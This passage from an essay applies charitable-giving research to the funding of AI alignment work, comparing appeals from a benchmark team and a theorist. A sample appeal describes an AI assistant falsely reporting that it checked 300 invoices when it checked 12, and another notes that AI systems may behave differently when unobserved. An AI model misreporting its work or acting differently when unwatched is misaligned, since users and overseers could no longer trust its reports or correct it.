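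Across 41 earlier effects, the average correlation between identifying a victim and the amount of help given is about 0.05. Maier and colleagues reanalysed those results with a method that corrects for unpublished failures and got 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that this method can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. The objection is reasonable, but even the uncorrected correlation would explain only a quarter of one per cent of the variation in help.

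The two replications failed to support the claim that people give more when they know who the victim is. Neither varied the description of what a charity does with the money, so neither tested whether a concrete project raises more than a general one. Details about a victim and details about a charity's work can even have opposite effects. In one experiment in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a personal letter about a child with cancer stirred more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but made people less willing to donate.

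The failures are still a reason to trust the Oxfam results less, because George Loewenstein worked on both sets of experiments, and both used similar methods and similarly small samples. No one seems to have retested the claim about projects at Majumder's scale, and the effect might be much smaller in a test that large.

Larger studies have tested a related question, whether people give more when they can choose the project. In a survey experiment with 7,383 potential donors in 25 countries, *Earmarking Donations to Charity* found that people were more willing to donate when they had this choice. Eckel, Herberich and Meer (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Directed Giving at a Public University*, let some prospective donors direct their gifts to the college they had graduated from. The offer did not change how many people gave, but it made the gifts larger. Very few donors used the option,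 so having it apparently mattered more than using it. However, Raff, Böhm and Fuchs (2025), in *Earmarking donations to boost study participation*, invited 6,711 psychology academics to answer a survey in return for a $5 donation, and letting them choose its purpose did not significantly raise participation. All three studies concern control over the money, which donors can have without any vivid detail.

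### Two appeals for alignment research

Applying any of this to alignment research is an inference from small gifts to aid charities. Suppose that the two applicants from the start, the benchmark team and the theorist, each write an appeal. The benchmark team's might read:

> In March an AI assistant told Dana, a bookkeeper, that it had checked 300 invoices when it had checked only 12. We will build 500 office tasks to catch false reports like this one and test a dozen widely used models on them. By December we will publish how often each model misreports, so that businesses can avoid the worst ones. A gift of $400 pays for one task.

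And the theorist's:

> AI systems may behave differently when nobody is checking them. We will study when inspecting a neural network's internals can support guarantees about its later behaviour. We will also develop definitions and proof techniques for a broad range of future oversight research. Gifts go to the programme's greatest needs.

The experiments predict that the first appeal would raise more, but they do not support all its features equally.

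| Feature | Benchmark appeal | Theory appeal | Evidence that it raises gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example of the work | Tasks that catch false reports | None | The Oxfam water experiments, both small |
| A consequence the donor can foresee | Businesses avoid the worst models | Possible use in later research | Clean against bottled water, hypothetical money |
| A gift tied to one item | $400 for one task | None | The bed-net experiment, which also changed the charity |
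| A named victim | Dana | None | Failed in large replications |

Dana is probably the most memorable part of the appeal and the least supported by evidence. Based on these findings, the team could cut the first two sentences with little or no loss.

The theorist could also add an example. The work might begin with a network that only adds two-digit numbers and fits on a single sheet of paper. Anyone can picture that, but a donor may well wonder what it has to do with dangerous AI. If so, the detail would help the theorist no more than bottled water helped Oxfam. The theorist's main handicap is that the work is far removed from any benefit, and better writing can only partly make up for that.

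Both kinds of alignment research also share a problem that Cryder and colleagues describe for prevention in general. There is no victim yet to feel sorry for, and success means that something does not happen. A benchmark avoids this problem because it produces a ranking whether or not it ever prevents a disaster. Cryder and colleagues suggest that large charities can avoid it too, by raising money with vivid projects and using their control over the budget to fund prevention. The first Oxfam experiment fits this, since people gave more after reading about water even though the text left Oxfam free to spend the money elsewhere. An alignment group could likewise feature its benchmark in the appeal and spend some of the proceeds on theory, but donors would have to leave their gifts unrestricted and the group would have to be open about the arrangement.

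### When detail is evidence

Favoring detailed proposals may be good sense rather than the bias described so far. A team that can say how many tasks it will build, and what each one costs, has probably tried building a few. Someone who writes a vague proposal may have no plan. Cryder and colleagues similarly suggest in their manuscript that details can make a charity seem more competent, though they did not test this.

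The reply partly applies even to their own experiments. Participants in the first experiment rated their familiarity with Oxfam at about 1.9 out of 7. For someone who hardly knows what Oxfam does, learning that it supplies clean water in West Africa is useful information, and giving more after reading it is not obviously a mistake. The working paper *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* provides evidence that attention matters too, reporting online and field experiments in which cues that carried no information still influenced giving. The same donor may respond to both information and attention, and the Oxfam experiments cannot separate the two effects.

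How much a funder should infer from a detailed plan depends on the kind of work. Suppose that half of all benchmark teams are competent, and that three in five competent teams can write a detailed plan but only one in five of the others can. A detailed plan then raises the chance that a team is competent from 50% to 75%, and a vague one lowers it to 33%. These numbers are invented, but this is a sound way for a funder to reason about benchmark teams.

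Now suppose that only one in ten theorists can say in advance what the third year will produce, and that this rate is the same for good and bad theorists. A funder then learns nothing about a theorist's competence from a vague plan, and should keep the chance of competence at 50%. But a funder who has learned from benchmark proposals to distrust vagueness will put it at 33%. If many funders did this, benchmarks and other evaluations would get a larger share of grants than they deserved, even though each funder was only trying to pick competent people.

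## Experiments on warm glow

Warm glow comes from the act of giving, whereas overhead aversion and the preference for tangible projects concern what a charity does with the gift. A donor who gives for this feeling can stop looking once a gift feels good, even if another project would use the money better.

### Two reasons to give

The standard model comes from Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*. A donor's satisfaction, or utility, depends on three amounts:

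U = u(x, G, g)

A donor spends x on themselves and gives g to a cause, which receives a total of G from all donors. The gift therefore counts twice, as g and as part of G. A pure altruist cares only about x and G, while a pure warm-glow giver cares only about x and g. An impure altruist cares about all three.

Let w be the donor's money and r the amount that everybody else gives. Then x + g = w, and G = g + r. Adding r to both sides of the first equation gives:

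x + G = w + r

A pure altruist acts as if dividing a single budget, w + r, between their own consumption, x, and the cause's total funding, G, where w is the altruist's own money and r is what the cause receives from everyone else. If the government taxes the altruist one dollar and gives it to the cause, w falls by a dollar and r rises by a dollar. The sum is unchanged, so the altruist wants the same x and G as before. Because the tax has already added a dollar to G, the altruist gives exactly one dollar less. Economists call this complete crowding out.

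If the extra dollar comes from a stranger and costs the donor nothing, the total available to the donor and the cause grows. The altruist spends some of the increase on themselves and leaves the rest with the cause, so their gift falls by less than a dollar. A warm-glow giver ignores r in both cases because it does not appear in u(x, g), and gives less after the tax only because they have less money.

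The table uses amounts from an experiment in *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2017). The altruist wants 60% of the purse to go to the cause, and the warm-glow giver gives away half of their own money. The mixed donor maximises 0.4 ln x + 0.5 ln G + 0.1 ln g, which puts five times as much weight on the total (G) as on the donor's own gift (g).

| Situation | Donor has | Others give | Altruist gives | Warm-glow giver gives | Mixed donor gives |
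|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $46 | $4 | $26.00 | $23.00 | $26.30 |
| Others give $6 more | $46 | $10 | $23.60 | $23.00 | $24.48 |
| A $6 tax on the donor pays for the increase | $40 | $10 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.91 |

The altruist starts with a purse of $50 and wants $30 of it to reach the cause. Others supply $4, so the altruist gives $26. After the tax, the purse and the target are unchanged, but others now supply $10, so the altruist's gift falls by the full $6. The warm-glow giver's gift falls by $3 and the mixed donor's by $5.39.

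### Gifts that change nothing

If warm glow exists, some people should give even when the charity gains nothing. Crumpler and Grossman tested this in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* with students at a university in Minnesota. Each student picked one of ten charities, to which the researchers promised $10. The student then received $10 ($15 in the last session) and could give any of it to the charity, but the researchers would cut their own contribution by the same amount. A student who gave $2 went home with $8, and the charity still got $10.

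A pure altruist would keep all the money. Of the 102 students who showed in a later question that they understood the arrangement, 57% gave something, and the average gift was 20.8% of the student's money.

Confusion could inflate these figures, since the only mistake a confused student could make was to give. After two sessions, Crumpler and Grossman added a short quiz just before the decision. Among students who understood the rules, the share who gave was 77% in the first two sessions and 51% in the rest, though the average gift hardly changed. Other motives for giving are harder to rule out. The gifts saved the researchers money, and a student who liked the researchers or thought they expected generosity had a reason to give other than warm glow.

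In similar experiments where the money did reach the charity, people gave between 30% and 49% of what they had. Dividing 20.8% by those figures would suggest that warm glow accounts for roughly 40% to 70% of giving. This estimate is crude because the studies differed in their participants and charities.

An earlier experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, which Crumpler and Grossman describe, suggests that donors can get warm glow from money they never chose to give. Some participants learned only that they had $15 and their charity had $5, or $18 and $2. Others learned that they had started with $20 and that a tax had moved $5 or $2 of it to the charity. The amounts were the same either way, so a pure altruist would have given the same. The tax crowded out gifts completely among participants who knew about it and not at all among the others. Those who knew apparently counted the tax as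 their own gift.

### When other people give more

Estimates of crowding out vary widely. In the laboratory studies that Crumpler and Grossman review, each dollar of outside money often reduces gifts by about 70 cents. A review of real government spending found a reduction of between half a cent and 35 cents per dollar. How much other people already give may explain part of the difference.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues tested this by pairing each of 85 students with a child whose home had suffered extensive fire damage. A foundation paid a fixed amount towards books for the child, and the student could add to it. Nobody else was buying the child books, so the researchers controlled all the funding apart from the student's gift. Each student made six decisions with different amounts of money, and the researchers carried out one of them.

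When the foundation's contribution rose from $4 to $10 and the student's money fell from $46 to $40, gifts fell by 97 cents for every extra dollar from the foundation, which made the students look like pure altruists. When the same $6 change started from a contribution of $28, their gifts fell by only 82 cents per dollar, so warm glow appeared to play a part. A researcher's conclusion about the same students would therefore depend on which contribution levels the experiment tested.

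The mixed donor in the table shows why. That donor gives about 90 cents less for each dollar others add when others start at $4, but only 73 cents less when they start at $28. Another book helps a child who has few books a lot, but it helps less as the child gets more. The satisfaction of having given stays the same, so it has more influence on the decision.

The evidence for this shift is moderate. Crowding out fell by 18 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.07. The 2014 version, *Why Do People Give?*, also reports a clearer difference when the foundation gave more and the student's money stayed the same. For each extra dollar the foundation gave, gifts fell by 55 cents at the lower level and 36 cents at the higher one.

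The share of giving attributed to warm glow depends on the method of calculation. If all the students are assumed to have the same preferences, warm glow accounts for only 4% to 6% of their gifts. Estimating each student's preferences separately raises this to between 22% and 33%, because a few strong warm-glow givers are no longer averaged with the rest. Using the second method, the researchers classified 37 students as pure altruists, 33 as having mixed motives and eight as giving only for warm glow. They could not classify the other seven. The eight who gave only for warm glow gave $21.54 on average, slightly more than the pure altruists' $20.43.

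Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimate that once others had given about $62, only warm glow would affect whether a typical student with $40 gave another dollar. By the same logic, a person who adds $500 to the field's $1.85 billion would be giving mostly for the satisfaction of giving. A donor who supplies half the field's money is in a different position, since the total depends heavily on that donor's choice. The inference about the small donor assumes that the need stays the same as the money grows, but many people in the field would say that the need has grown faster.

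### Splitting a gift

Warm glow could also affect which projects people choose. Null (2011), in *Warm glow, information, and inefficient charitable giving*, studied this with more than 200 donors from Kiwanis, Lions and Rotary clubs in California. Each divided $100 among their club and three development charities with similar missions (CARE, Mercy Corps and Oxfam America). At each session, Null carried out one decision by one randomly chosen member.

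When the three charities each received a matching dollar for every dollar given, about 70% of participants supported more than one. The matching rates then changed to 50 cents, $1 and $1.50 per dollar. Anyone who had considered the charities equally good should now have given everything to the one with the highest rate. Giving $20 to each would attract $60 in matching money, while giving $60 to the best-matched charity would attract $90. Only 11 of the 146 people who had split their gifts switched completely. Most of the others moved part of their money or none of it, and 23 moved some toward charities with lower rates. Excluding the 44 participants who changed nothing, the group gave up matching money worth about 25% of its gifts.

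To test whether the splitters were insuring themselves against a bad choice, Null introduced a 20% chance that each charity's matching money would not arrive, then offered a guarantee in exchange for a lower matching rate. People who responded by spreading their gifts more evenly, or who accepted the guarantee, were probably averse to risk. In an earlier working paper, Null put 29 splitters in this group and attributed the behaviour of the other 60, about two-thirds, to warm glow.

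That fraction was reached by elimination, which assumes there are only two reasons to split a gift, but there are others. Over 80% of the people who supported several charities divided their money equally. Savers often do the same with the funds in a retirement plan, presumably for reasons other than warm glow. Some participants may also have believed that one charity ran better programmes, a difference the matching rates did not reflect. Among 191 regular laboratory participants, mostly students, just over half of those who split their gifts did so in a way that fitted warm glow. The published abstract gives no fraction, and in it Null calls the evidence "suggestive".

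Participants could also pay $5 out of their gift to learn which of the three charities would receive $3 for every dollar given, while the other two received $1.50. If someone was giving $60 in equal parts, buying this information would have brought the charities $40 more in total. Only 58 of the 140 people whose gifts were large enough to make the information worthwhile bought it. Many of the others had probably misjudged its value and were not indifferent to results, since 40% of the participants also turned down a similar deal when the profit would have been their own.

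The most persuasive evidence of warm glow in this study concerns restricted gifts. Null asked both groups to support a charity that built latrines and provided vaccines. Total giving rose by 8% when they could restrict their gifts to one programme. About two-thirds of those who did so then gave the charity permission to ignore the restriction. Even when a restriction reduced the matching rate by 10 cents, 59 people restricted their gifts and then waived the restriction. It is hard to explain why they gave up matching money for a restriction they then waived if they cared only about the result, although they may have wanted to tell the charity which programme they preferred.

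After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, Médecins Sans Frontières needed about €25 million for its medical work in the region and received €105 million within a week. When it asked donors to let it spend the money elsewhere, fewer than 1% wanted a refund.

*Cost-(in)effective public good provision* (Chan, Knowles and colleagues, 2021) tests more directly whether warm-glow givers waste more. In the experiment, 201 people played a game in groups of three, in which each player could put up to ten points into each of four funds. A point in the best fund paid every player about twice as much as a point in the worst, so using a worse fund before filling the best was wasteful. A separate donation task sorted players by their motives for giving. On a scale from 0 (no waste) to 1 (as much waste as possible), warm-glow givers scored 0.33, people with mixed motives 0.34, pure altruists 0.29 and people who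 had donated nothing 0.20.

Warm-glow givers did waste significantly more than non-donors. But the theory is about the gap between warm-glow givers and pure altruists, which could easily be chance, especially with only 17 pure altruists in the sample. Pure altruists should have scored 0, so much of the waste must have come from something other than warm glow, such as habit or careless play. The sorting of players into types is also doubtful, because only 8.5% of these players counted as pure altruists, compared with 44% of the students who bought books.

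### Predictions for research funding

None of these experiments involved people who fund research, so applying the results to them is a prediction. In the basic model, a donor cares only about their own consumption (x) and the size of their gift (g). Such a donor gets as much satisfaction from funding a theorem that is never proved as from funding a finished benchmark, and so might be unusually patient with theorists. Warm glow favours legible outputs only if some gifts of the same size are more satisfying than others, perhaps because the donor can picture the work or take credit for it.

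One prediction is that funders will make many small grants. If the satisfaction from supporting each recipient fades as the grant grows, ten grants of $100,000 will feel better than one of $1 million, even when one applicant is clearly the best. A preference for small grants would favour benchmarks over slower theoretical work. The 33 grants that grantmaking.ai made from $1 million, at about $30,000 each, fit this prediction.

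Small grants to many groups are as consistent with diversification as with warm glow. Suppose that $1 million gives any one approach to alignment a 20% chance of working, and that a second million raises this to 25%. Splitting $2 million between two independent approaches gives a 36% chance that at least one works, so even a funder with no interest in warm glow would split the money. Grant size is therefore weak evidence of a funder's motives. A better test would be whether funders keep supporting a weaker group after learning that a stronger one could use the same money.

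Warm glow might also make a funder want to be the person who made a named result possible. Duncan (2004), in *A theory of impact philanthropy*, models donors who want to make a difference personally and whose satisfaction can fall when other people contribute. According to Duncan, such donors prefer targeted gifts. In alignment research, they would rather pay for a whole benchmark than for a tenth of a laboratory's running costs.

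A funder who avoids a project that others are about to fund may want credit, or may be a pure altruist who sees that the gift would add little. A funder may also restrict a grant because they doubt the laboratory would spend it well, and in Null's experiment about a third of the people who restricted their gifts refused to let the charity override the restrictions. The two motives would produce different reactions if a second funder offered to pay for the entire project on the same terms. An altruist would be pleased and spend the money elsewhere, while someone who wanted the credit would be disappointed.

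The last prediction is that funders will spend little to find out what their past grants achieved. In a model by the economist Niehaus, donors who want to believe they are making a difference already have a reason to think well of the charity, so evidence can only discourage them. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which many people would not pay even a minimal fee to learn how efficient a charity was. They also cite a study by Karlan and Wood in which many donors gave no more after reading evidence that a charity was effective.

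A funder could also skip such reviews because they cost too much. A $10,000 review of the $37,000 grant to SecureBio would be worthwhile only if it greatly improved later grants, and a review of the theorist's second year might reveal nothing, however much the funder spent on it. One could compare how much the same person spends checking a $1 million investment and a $1 million grant, much as Null compared information for charities with information for personal profit. But investments are easier to check, so even a large difference would not prove that warm glow caused it.

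Whatever the reason, a lack of reviews would probably hurt the theorist more, since the benchmark team's funder will see the published ranking anyway.

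## Whether large donors and professional grantmakers behave differently

Few people in these experiments gave away more than $100, while alignment research depends mostly on professionals spending very rich donors' money. The hypothesis is weakest here, because a billionaire may care more about results than someone answering a fundraising letter does, and a grantmaker may get little warm glow from giving away someone else's money.

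### Evidence in a fundraising letter

*The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) reports the most relevant experiment on larger donors, though it defined "large" as $100 or more. Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that advises organisations making small loans in developing countries, wrote to past donors in June 2007 and again in October 2008. The researchers randomly varied whether the letter included scientific evidence that the charity's programmes worked.

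Both versions of the 2007 letter began with Sebastiana, a widow in the high Andes with nine children and a new loan of $64. The ordinary version ended with a paragraph about her hope of buying some land and her young son running up to hug her. The other version replaced that paragraph with research from Peru showing that women who received business training with their loans earned higher profits than women who received only loans. The 2008 letter gave more detail about the evidence, reporting that profits rose by 16%, or 27% in bad months, and explaining that medical researchers routinely use the same kind of randomised test.

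The charity sent 34,673 letters to 21,643 people, and about 17.4% of the letters brought in a gift within five months. Adding evidence changed that rate by 0.04 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from about −1.2 to 1.3, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely.

Larger and smaller donors seem to have reacted differently. According to *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, people who had previously given at least $100 gave an average of $92.17 without evidence of the aid's effectiveness and $12.98 more with it. Among those who had given less, 27.5% donated without the evidence, and the share was 1.4 percentage points lower with it. These figures apparently describe people who had given within the past year, since the response rate across the whole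 mailing was much lower.

This difference is stronger than most found by splitting a null result into subgroups, which often produces differences by chance. In Karlan and Wood's main analysis, each doubling of a person's previous gift raised the effect of the evidence on the chance of giving by about 1.5 percentage points (p ≈ 0.001). But when they divided donors into four groups by previous gift size, no group showed a significant effect on its own. The data therefore support a difference between larger and smaller donors better than they support the claim that evidence attracts one group or repels the other.

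The pattern was also stronger among people who had given in the past year. Karlan and Wood suggest that other recipients were less likely to open the letter. This is plausible, but the gap between recent and less recent donors could easily be chance. The mailings also differed, although the analysis allows for this. People who had given more than $100 received first-class letters in closed envelopes, while everyone else received window envelopes sent by cheaper post. The researchers knew recipients' income and education only from their neighbourhoods, so larger donors may have been better at understanding the research.

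Karlan and Wood's explanation is that larger donors are more altruistic and smaller ones give more for warm glow. Their mathematical model doesn't establish this, because in the model, gifts grow with altruism only if pure altruists give more than pure warm-glow givers, and shrink with it if they give less. Among the students who bought books for children after a fire, the warm-glow givers gave slightly more. An experiment by DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, which Karlan and Wood describe, supports the explanation better. Letting some households avoid a door-to-door fundraiser reduced small gifts but not larger ones, as one would expect if social pressure mainly produces small gifts.

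The result comes from $100 donors and may not hold for a funder that expects to give $1 billion in a year, which is ten million times as much. Even if it does hold, it may not help the theorist. The charity had evidence to offer because somebody had compared the profits of women with and without the training. The benchmark team could offer similar evidence, such as a count of the businesses that switched models after reading its ranking, but the theorist would have nothing comparable for years. A large donor who wants evidence of results could therefore favour legible work as much as a small donor who wants something easy to picture.

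### Expert reviewers and novel research

Scientists who review grant applications may be a better comparison for professional grantmakers than donors are. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied such reviewers by redesigning part of a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 single-author proposals for research on endocrine disease, each about six pages long. The researchers recruited 142 scientists from the school, who had published an average of about 100 papers each, and gave each scientist 15 randomly chosen proposals with the authors' names removed. Reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact on patients, disease care or research. The 12 best proposals won $2,500 each and improved their authors' chances of sharing $1 million in later grants.

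A librarian labelled every proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its terms that had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel (95% interval 1.4 to 3.9), or about one standard deviation of all the scores. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth, but a little extra novelty raised the scores of more conventional proposals.

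This estimate is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. The researchers couldn't randomly assign novelty to proposals, so they had to adjust for other differences, such as the topic and the author's publication record. They had the necessary information for only 689 of the 2,130 scores. With about 14 reviewers per proposal, those scores cover roughly 49 proposals, which is few for so many adjustments. Boudreau and colleagues also concede that very novel research may be worse on average, in which case reviewers were right to mark it down.

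Later studies mostly support this. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examined more than 100,000 grants made between 1980 and 2015 by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. It used four measures of risk, including how far a project departed from the investigator's earlier work and how much it stood out in its field. On all four, riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. But reviewers have seen some results by the time they consider a renewal, so they may have been rejecting risky projects that had already failed. In a 2023 Brookings paper on an earlier version of the research, Azoulay also noted that the data cover only funded grants. They cannot show whether reviewers penalise risk in initial applications.

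Reviewers may pay more attention to what could go wrong. In an experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022), scientists read invented comments on research proposals and then scored the proposals themselves. A proposal's risks predicted the scores more strongly than its strengths did. Another explanation, from *Choose Your Moments*, is that funding agencies usually average reviewers' scores, and novel ideas rarely please everyone. A proposal that receives two 10s and two 2s averages 6 and loses to one that receives four 7s. Averaging cannot explain the medical school result, though, because reviewers there disagreed no more about novel proposals than about familiar ones.

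Research can be novel and still legible, as the first benchmark for a newly discovered danger would be. A theorist who spends five years extending a familiar framework might produce work that is hard to evaluate but not especially novel. The medical studies are relevant to theoretical work only when it has few precedents, and even then applying them to alignment is an inference from another field.

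Alignment funders may also be more tolerant of strange ideas than medical reviewers. In Smith's interview, Berger recalls that people found Coefficient Giving's interest in AI safety weird ten years ago. He says the organisation funded it anyway because a small chance of a very large outcome justified the attention. This is a point against the hypothesis, though accepting an unusual cause is easier than choosing the right unusual proposal within it, which requires a new judgment for each proposal.

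### Researchers judging research

Boudreau and colleagues have firmer evidence on how experts treat their own specialty, because they assigned reviewers at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, probably because specialists notice problems that outsiders miss. The difference between the closest and most distant pairings was about 0.9 points (95% interval 0.2 to 1.5).

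The finding complicates a complaint made in 2025 by the former head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, that AI safety grantmakers fund too much research on AI governance and too little political advocacy. On the major funders' grantmaking teams, he counted about four people with research backgrounds for every advocate, and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good. In his view, grantmakers find research familiar and comfortable, and often know the researchers. Written scoring rubrics could correct this by making evaluators award points for stated achievements and explain any exceptions, but he found that the main funders didn't use them.

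He had a stake in the argument, since several of these funders had rejected his group and it had run out of money. His evidence about staff backgrounds is also hard to interpret. He estimated that the governance field had three researchers for every advocate, so funders who hired from it without favoring either would have ended up with a similar mix.

Coefficient praised the group's policy work but doubted its ability as a lobbyist. It also set a higher bar for lobbying groups because their less favourable tax treatment makes money for them scarcer. Its published criteria for governance grants included an applicant's record, judgement and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed the criteria as a whole instead of assigning points. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, had evaluators score applications from −5 to +5 and funded those that averaged above a threshold, but the evaluators had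 no common rubric. One of its managers said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another thought cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgement.

Another grantmaker worried that applicants would exploit a rubric. For example, an advocacy group could arrange hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff if the funder awarded points for them. The critic replied that a good rubric would also score the quality of the meetings, and that funders could still overrule it. This seems reasonable for advocacy, where meetings and changes to bills are at least easy to identify. A rubric for alignment research would have more trouble assessing the theorist's work. Points for papers or citations would reward the benchmark team in the first year, while points for "progress towards a theorem" would require the expert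 judgement that the rubric was supposed to constrain.

It isn't clear whether grantmakers with a research background judge research proposals more generously. The medical school result suggests they are harsher, but its reviewers worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals. Boudreau and colleagues contrast it with Li's study of committees at the National Institutes of Health, which were more likely to fund applicants who had cited their members. Those committees discussed applications together and knew the applicants' names. AI safety is a small field in which grantmakers often know the applicants, so its grantmaking is probably more like the committees' reviews than the medical school's.

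Even if the critic is right about governance, the bias he describes is towards familiar work rather than work with measurable outputs. Advocacy produces plenty that a funder can count, yet by his account funders still preferred research. A grantmaker who trained as a theorist might likewise favour theory because it is familiar.

### Thirty million dollars each

Grantmakers with no biases could still favour legible work if they had too little time. In spring 2026, Coefficient's AI staff told potential applicants for grantmaking jobs that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. They said that if they hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. Hazell has made a similar case from the record of Coefficient's technical safety team, which tripled in size as its annual grants grew from $40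 million to over $140 million. The team estimates that its impact per dollar stayed about the same, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

An occasional evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was sceptical. That fund recruits people for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants, many to well-known groups. If this works, he asked, why couldn't Coefficient simply give another $10 million each to organisations such as METR and MATS? Coefficient replied that some groups were trying to rely less on its money, others were waiting for a review that nobody had time to do, and others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard. The last reason means that staff time isn't the only limit, since a funder with a lower standard could spend more without hiring anyone.

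Still, professional grantmakers have little time to evaluate each grant. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year and moves $30 million has to move about $17,000 an hour. At that average, the $37,000 grant for SecureBio's benchmarks would get about two hours of attention. A theorist asking for $150,000 would get nine hours, even if the mathematics took a week to follow. Theory is a poor use of a grantmaker's time because the grants are small and take a long time to evaluate.

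A simple model shows how this affects the choice of projects. Let p be the chance that a proposal turns out to be worth funding, v the good it would then do, and t the hours needed to find out. A grantmaker who wants to do the most good in limited time should start with the proposals for which this is highest:

p × v / t

Suppose 30 benchmark proposals take five hours each to assess and ten theory proposals take 25 hours each. Suppose also that one in five of each kind is worth funding and that the good ones are equally valuable. In that case, the grantmaker should assess every benchmark proposal before starting on the theory proposals.

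| Hours available | Benchmark proposals read | Theory proposals read | Expected benchmark grants | Expected theory grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 | 30 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 400 | 30 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

With 400 hours of review time, a quarter of the grants go to theory, which matches its share of the good proposals, but with 100 hours none do. Reading the theory proposals first would make sense only if a theory grant did more than five times as much good as a benchmark grant. These numbers are invented, but the grantmaker in the example has no taste for vivid projects and gets no satisfaction from giving, so the bias comes entirely from the time it takes to judge each proposal.

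The model can be tested by checking whether funders support a larger share of slow-to-judge work as they hire more staff. They should if lack of time is the problem, whereas a team that simply likes benchmarks would keep funding the same mix. Coefficient's technical team grew fast enough to allow a before-and-after comparison, although the available projects changed too.

Grant size could also help show whether funders' choices reflect a lack of time or warm glow, which predicts many small grants. Funders who are short of time should make fewer, larger grants, because checking a $5 million proposal doesn't take ten times as long as checking one for $500,000. Coefficient's $36 million grant to Redwood Research fits a lack of time better. Funders save even more time by making large grants to groups they already know, which helps an established theory group but not a new theorist.

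Coefficient's AI staff, however, say they now put more effort into finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, even though this takes far more work per dollar than answering applications. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for it. The change could help illegible work if the staff look for it, but it also leaves researchers with fewer ways to propose ideas the staff haven't thought of.

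### The donors from Anthropic

Anthropic's share sale may add thousands of donors to a field that now depends on a handful. About half of the company's staff take part in its donation programme (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*), and Pollard puts total staff at 5,300, which implies roughly 2,650 donors. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, or nearly $9 million each on average, though early employees probably pledged much of it. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer staff. At $95 a share, these matches would be worth another $53 billion.

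The founders' larger pledges are less certain. Anthropic describes them in its filing for the share sale as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. They may also have to wait up to a year before selling or giving away most of their shares. The company has separately put shares worth about $74 billion into its Public Benefit Fund, but has announced no timetable for spending the money.

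Alignment research will compete for this wealth with charities working on global health and animal welfare, which are also preparing for it. Anthropic has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a social services charity and a firefighters' toy programme. These causes are all very tangible, but a company's support for its neighbours is weak evidence of how its employees will give.

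Almost all of these people will be large donors by the standard of Karlan and Wood's mailing. Some may also fit the altruistic profile. Pollard recounts a car journey on which two of the founders, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, discussed "thoroughly investigating what kinds of charitable causes could do the most good" when they were doctoral students. If they still think this way, they may respond well to evidence and therefore favour projects that can produce it soon.

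Donors who build AI models for a living might more closely resemble the medical school's reviewers. They could follow technical proposals that most donors couldn't, but they might also be harder on work close to their own. An employee who studies the internals of neural networks could find several faults in the theorist's plan and none in a benchmark for office tasks. This inference is speculative because the employees will be spending their own money, unlike the reviewers.

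In other respects, the employees may behave like ordinary donors. Most have demanding jobs and no experience of making grants. Some will put their shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which the holder can recommend grants later. Canelakes notes that these accounts have no annual payout requirement. Someone who gives mainly for warm glow may be satisfied once the shares are in the account and be in little hurry to choose a recipient. A careful altruist might wait just as long in order to choose well, so we couldn't infer a donor's motive from the delay.

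Employees could instead hand the decisions to Coefficient or another adviser. Berger told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much Coefficient would grow, because Anthropic's donors are separate individuals. If most of them delegate, the same few grantmakers will have to allocate even more money per hour of work. If they choose for themselves, the average results of the charity experiments will become more relevant.

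A group this large would also allow a direct test of the hypothesis. Daffy, one of the companies that manage donor-advised funds for Anthropic's staff, could describe an alignment project's first-year outputs to some users and its long-term aim to others, then compare how much each set of users gave. It could also offer everyone a free specialist review of the project and see who read it before giving.

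## What Coefficient Giving has funded since 2024

Coefficient Giving supplies over half of the field's listed money, so a preference for visible results there would matter more than the same preference at any other funder. In October 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, an outsider reviewed its public grants list and found that 68% of the $28 million in technical AI safety grants so far that year had gone to evaluations and benchmarks, which looked like evidence of such a preference. The funder has since changed its staff, calls for proposals and scale of giving, so we can now ask whether the tilt outlasted the circumstances that produced it.

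### Counting grants by their titles

The figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024), which took a few hours to produce. The analyst downloaded the list of grants, kept those for risks from advanced AI, removed those about policy and sorted the rest by topic, usually from the grant's name alone. A name like "general support" doesn't show whether the recipient will build tests or prove theorems, and the analyst warned that the analysis definitely contained errors.

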